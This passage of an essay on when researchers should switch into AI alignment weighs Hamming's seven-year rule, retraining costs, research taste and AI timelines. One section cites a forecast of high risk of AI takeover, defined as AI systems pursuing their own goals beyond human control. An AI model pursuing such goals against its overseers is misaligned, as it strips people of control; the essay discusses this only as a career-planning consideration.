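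### Three ways to make the switch

Hamming stopped working on error-correcting codes entirely, which was easier because Bell Labs kept paying him. A physicist who moves from a university to an alignment organization leaves a job as well as a field, and may find it hard to return.

The physicist Mark Raizen recommends a slower method in *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* (Physics Today, 2024). He says the safe way is to phase out the old area while adding a new one. He admits this is difficult, because people who have begun something new often lose interest in the old work, and a bored supervisor can't motivate students. His own change was more deliberate. Around 2001, he decided to stop studying cold atoms in lattices of light after more than a decade, although he had funding, a reputation and a network of colleagues. Money from his endowed chair helped him start again.

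Alexie Leauthaud, an astrophysicist in the same article, has managed to overlap two fields. She spends about three-quarters of her time on astrophysics and a quarter on climate change adaptation, and plans to shift further towards climate. She does both at one university, and started with a course and small grants that she could fit around her other duties. The ARC physicist tried something similar and failed within months. He had two employers on opposite sides of the country, and one was a small team whose ideas changed while he was away. Overlap seems to suit people who control their own projects better than people who are joining someone else's.

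A full-time visit with an end date helped him most, because it let him test the work without resigning. Fellowships offer a more formal version of this trial. The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship pays established researchers their salary for a year while they learn a new field from a mentor, and then lets them apply for up to $1.5 million over five years. MATS lasts twelve weeks, with a possible extension of six to twelve months. But a trial doesn't remove the risk to a researcher's reputation. Mark Bowick, who has worked in both string theory and soft matter, told Physics Today that new colleagues can see someone who changes fields as a dilettante, while old colleagues think they are "washed up".

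### When AI changes the field people are leaving

Hamming worried that scientists would fall behind their fields, but he doesn't seem to have considered that a machine might take over the research. Many young mathematicians now have to consider it. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October. Of those who answered, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, and that 76.3 per cent expected it to make a tenure-track job harder to get.

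Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, and opinions may have changed since. People who say they are less likely to stay may not leave, though Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, treats the results as a sign of a dying field.

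The survey is also weak evidence that people are moving into alignment. The researchers published half of the written answers. In those, one person said the main change they were considering was a move into AI safety, which they would make only if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed they could make a difference. Several others thought the danger to humanity mattered far more than the danger to mathematics, but did not say they planned to work on it. Others expected to wait, or to study something more applied.

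Some answers raise a difficulty for Hamming's advice to start again on small problems. One respondent owed their first paper to a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed, which AI could now do easily. Another feared that entry-level problems would disappear. If they do, newcomers to any mathematical field, including alignment theory, will find it harder to learn by working on small problems. A mathematician who leaves number theory because AI can prove her theorems should expect it to prove theorems about alignment too, so her reason for moving has to be that the results matter more.

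## When is it better to stay and build depth?

Anyone who leaves a field gives up some of what they have built there. Hamming gave good reasons not to leave lightly, several of them in the same talk as the seven-year rule.

### Knowledge as compound interest

At Bell Labs, Hamming discovered that the statistician John Tukey was slightly younger than he was but knew far more. He asked their boss, Hendrik Bode, how anyone Tukey's age could know so much. Bode said Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for as many years. Hamming took this to mean that knowledge and productivity grow like compound interest, since the more people know, the faster they learn. He claimed that someone who works 10 per cent more than an equally able colleague will produce more than twice as much.

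In the 1997 book, Hamming put the interest rate at "well over 6%". Suppose that ability grows by a fixed percentage each year, and that 10 per cent more effort raises this percentage by a tenth. At 6 per cent growth, the harder worker would be only 25 per cent ahead after forty years. For the harder worker to be twice as productive by then, the growth rate would have to be about 21 per cent, which would multiply ability about 2,000 times over a career. Hamming was probably exaggerating, but slower compounding can still matter.

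The same arithmetic gives a rough condition for changing fields every seven years. At 6 per cent growth, a researcher's ability multiplies by 1.5 in seven years. She must carry at least two-thirds of it into each new field, or she will start each one with less ability than she had at the start of the last. At 10 per cent growth, she needs to carry over only about half. This is a good reason to move only to nearby areas, as Hamming advised.

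His argument was mainly about working harder, though, and Tukey himself had changed fields. Tukey began as a chemist, took graduate mathematics courses as an undergraduate, and recalled that he "fell over the fence into mathematics" in 1937.

Hamming's remarks on commitment are a clearer argument for staying. He thought creative ideas come from the subconscious, which will work on a problem only if the person gives it nothing else to do. He also said most great scientists keep in mind ten to twenty important problems they can't yet solve, and drop everything else when a new idea might help solve one. A list like that probably takes years to build, and someone who changes fields has to start a new one.

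But people can also stay with a problem for too long. In a 1993 version of the talk, Hamming gave the example of Einstein, who spent most of his later life looking for a unified theory of physics without significant results. Hamming thought this mistake was quite common, but he had no test for spotting it in advance. Whether someone who persists is called stubborn or strong-willed depends on whether they turn out to be right.

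### The drunken sailor

Hamming's book also compares a career without a goal to a drunken sailor's walk. After *n* random steps, the sailor will be about √*n* steps from where he began, but if there is a pretty girl in one direction, he will tend to walk towards her and cover a distance proportional to *n*.

Changing fields every seven years would divide a 42-year career into six steps. Six one-unit steps in the same direction end six units from the start, while six in random directions end about √6, or 2.4, units away, by the square-root rule that Quanta Magazine (2016) explains in a puzzle about a drunkard. The 2.4 is a root-mean-square distance. If each step can only go left or right, the simple average distance is about 1.9.

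A nearby move isn't a random step, however. Suppose that each step turns away from the previous one by a fixed angle θ, to the left or right with equal probability. The root-mean-square distance *d* after *n* steps is then given by:

*d*² = *n* + 2 × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *n* − 1, of (*n* − *k*) cos^*k* θ

With turns of 30 degrees, the sailor ends up about 5.3 units from the start after six steps, so little progress is lost. With 60-degree turns the distance is 3.75 units, and with right-angle turns it is 2.4, the same as in a completely random walk. Most of the objection therefore doesn't apply to moves into nearby fields.

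Distance is also a poor measure of progress for someone who set off in the wrong direction or kept going the same way after the world changed. A goal keeps the sailor on course, and it can outlast several changes of field. Hamming spent Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, thinking about questions such as where computing was heading. He said this kept him moving in a more or less straight line, although he changed areas several times. The comparison is therefore a good argument against drifting, but a weak one against changing fields repeatedly in pursuit of the same goal.

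### What does a switch cost?

A simple illustration gives a sense of the cost. Suppose a researcher's time horizon, the number of years in which she expects her work still to matter, is *H* years. Her present work is worth one unit a year, so staying is worth *H* in total. If she retrains for *T* years, produces nothing in that time and then does work worth *v* a year, moving is worth *v*(*H* − *T*). Moving is therefore better if:

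*v* > *H* / (*H* − *T*)

| Retraining time | Horizon of 3 years | Horizon of 7 years | Horizon of 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 2 years | 3.00 | 1.40 | 1.11 |
| 5 years | Never worthwhile | 3.50 | 1.33 |

Someone with a three-year horizon who spends two years retraining has only one year left for the new work, so that work has to be worth three times as much per year as the old to make up for the switch. Two years of retraining hardly matter over a twenty-year horizon.

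The calculation is too pessimistic about switching in some ways. Most people produce something while they learn. If the researcher works at half her eventual value during the two years, the required ratio for a three-year horizon falls from 3 to 1.5. Skills that carry over lower it further by shortening the retraining. The horizon in her old field may also be shorter than in the new one, for example if she expects AI to take over her kind of mathematics first.

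It also leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose she has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in the new field, and otherwise returns to her old work after two years. With a seven-year horizon, the required ratio rises from 1.4 to 1.8. If she couldn't return and produced nothing after failing, it would be 2.8.

Alignment work may also be worth most when people do it soon, before AI systems become harder to control. If its value halves every two years, someone who spends two years retraining misses half of the total value she could have added. However, urgent work may be worth far more per year. Even a threefold reduction won't deter someone who thinks that alignment matters a hundred times more than her current research. For her, the calculation is mainly a reason to find a quick way into the field. It matters more to someone whose present work is already useful, such as a security engineer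 who could protect AI models without retraining as an interpretability researcher.

### How long might the work matter?

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and being in charge, with a person who wanted to stop them as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

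Even if the risk of a takeover within three years is high, a researcher's later years still count, because the takeover might not happen. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent every year and the researcher's work matters only until a takeover. The first year of a twenty-year career then counts in full, the second counts as 0.9 of a year, the third as 0.81, and so on. The twenty years are worth about 8.8 full ones, and two years of retraining use up 1.9 of them. To make up for that, each year of the new work must be worth 1.28 times a year of the old, compared with 1.11 times if there were no risk. With a 30 per cent risk every year, it must be worth about twice as much.

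Work can also stop mattering without a takeover, if AI gets better at it than people are. In Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview, Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers, considers three timelines for when AI will outperform people at most tasks, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades. He thinks people should take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research within the next few years.

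A seven-year cycle fits the longer AI timelines but not the shorter ones. Someone who entered alignment in late 2026 would be due to move in late 2033, and on the shorter timelines their work might have stopped mattering years earlier. Short timelines also make it harder to work on what Hamming called acorns, small problems that might grow into important ones. If someone expects to have only three years, a problem that might take fifteen to lead to something important is a poor choice.

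Short horizons also weaken the case for building depth, because at 10 per cent growth a year, ability takes more than seven years to double. People who expect to have little time have the most reason to use the depth they already have, either by staying or by moving to a nearby field that needs little retraining.

### How long does research judgement take to build?

Newcomers can start contributing to some alignment research quickly. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads an interpretability team, advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects lasting one to five days each. He then recommends working on larger projects in sprints of one or two weeks, and dropping a project after each sprint unless it looks truly promising. He says the people he mentors at MATS, many of them completely new to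 the subject, can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months.

That suggests a retraining time well under the two years in the illustration. But MATS fellows are highly selected and have expert help, and Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone. Publishing a paper is also easier than knowing which paper is worth writing.

Researchers call this second ability research taste, which includes having good ideas and predicting which will work. Nanda says it develops slowly because people wait a long time to find out whether their choices were right. Novices often become confident in their ideas well before they can recognize bad ones. He advises them not to worry about taste at first, and instead to take an idea from a mentor or make a small extension to a published paper.

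Employers struggle to find this ability. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025, and describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Organizations said that three-month fellowships were often too short to show whether researchers could work independently or did well only under close supervision. The interviews record impressions rather than measurements, and MATS has an interest in finding a need for training, but the findings fit Nanda's account. A career-switcher may be able to contribute to someone else's research programme within months but need much longer to lead a good one.

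Nanda prefers breadth to depth for beginners, but he means trying many projects within interpretability. Specializing early would commit them to a topic before they could judge it well. A long qualification can have the same drawback. As *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* points out, a doctorate takes three to seven years, which is a long time for someone who expects powerful AI soon. However, doctoral students do research as they learn, so not all of that time is lost.

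The balance is different for people who don't do technical research. Participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing* suggested that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks. Senior roles also need professional judgement, outside contacts and experience of organizations, which take years or even decades to build. Someone who first built depth in another profession may therefore be better prepared for these jobs than someone who moved early.

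### Should experienced alignment researchers move on?

Hamming said that people should shift areas within their field, so long-serving alignment researchers could follow his seven-year rule without leaving alignment. For example, a researcher who moved from interpretability to AI control would take on new problems and methods while still using what they know about how AI systems fail.

Nanda has made a change of this kind within interpretability. He was once very excited about reverse engineering models completely, but now thinks this "seems basically doomed". He believes models have some high-level structure that people can understand and a long tail of minor rules of thumb that people mostly can't. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's shift to work that bears on safety problems in today's models and that researchers can test on measurable tasks.

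Nanda's reasons for changing were unrelated to how long he had spent on the earlier goal. He says that his field often has fads, in which a line of research is very popular for about a year before people discover its limits. One of his examples is the run of papers making small improvements to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. He co-wrote some of these papers. A researcher who waited seven years before reconsidering their direction could miss several such changes.

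If an experienced researcher leaves alignment altogether, the field loses their mentoring as well as their research. MATS Research found that organizations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, even when they had money to hire. Hamming might reply that someone who has gone stale will teach stale methods. If so, changing problems within alignment could help, and they could still mentor others.

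### Does AI make depth less valuable?

AI assistance makes it easier to enter a field. Nanda thought better AI models were a good part of the reason his MATS fellows improved so strikingly over six months. In September 2025 he wrote that the models often beat novices but struggled to beat experts. That is already out of date in mathematics, where AI has since solved open problems that had defeated experts. If a newcomer can get explanations, code and calculations from a model, long practice in producing them is worth less.

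Depth may become more valuable for choosing and checking work as AI speeds up carrying it out. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight to carry out and two to choose the question and check the results. If AI makes carrying it out ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, and choosing and checking take up 71 per cent of that time instead of 20 per cent. An expert who can choose and check twice as fast would then shorten the project by more than a third, compared with a tenth before AI.

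The people MATS Research interviewed had seen something similar. Senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively because they could recognize badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted it, and someone had to rewrite it later. Organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and to value research taste and strategic judgement more. They may be right, but senior people have a reason to believe that seniority will stay useful. AI could also become better than people at choosing problems and checking work.

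Checking won't always need a human expert either. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but for now somebody has to judge whether the theorem is relevant to a real AI system.

### Chandrasekhar's alternative

The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar built depth and still changed subjects. He would study one area for years, write a systematic book about it and then move to another. His books covered the structure of stars (1939), the motions of stars (1942), how radiation passes through matter (1950), the stability of fluids (1961), rotating bodies held together by gravity (1969) and black holes (1983). The gaps between these books ranged from three to fourteen years and averaged just under nine, though people often describe his pattern as a ten-year cycle.

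These were nearby moves, because he could bring his mathematical technique to each new subject. He moved after he had formed his own view of a subject and written it up, which is a better sign that someone is ready to leave than a fixed number of years. He was 72 when the book on black holes appeared, so he was still productive late in his career. But he was an exceptional scientist, and nobody knows how he would have done had he stayed with stars.

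Writing a book also passes on some of what the writer has learned. Hamming told the 1986 audience that future generations would value books that set out the essential ideas and left out the less fruitful methods. Few people in alignment can count on ten years for each subject, and a textbook on a fast-changing technique might be out of date before it was finished. A short account of what worked and what failed would take much less time and could save the next person from repeating the failures.
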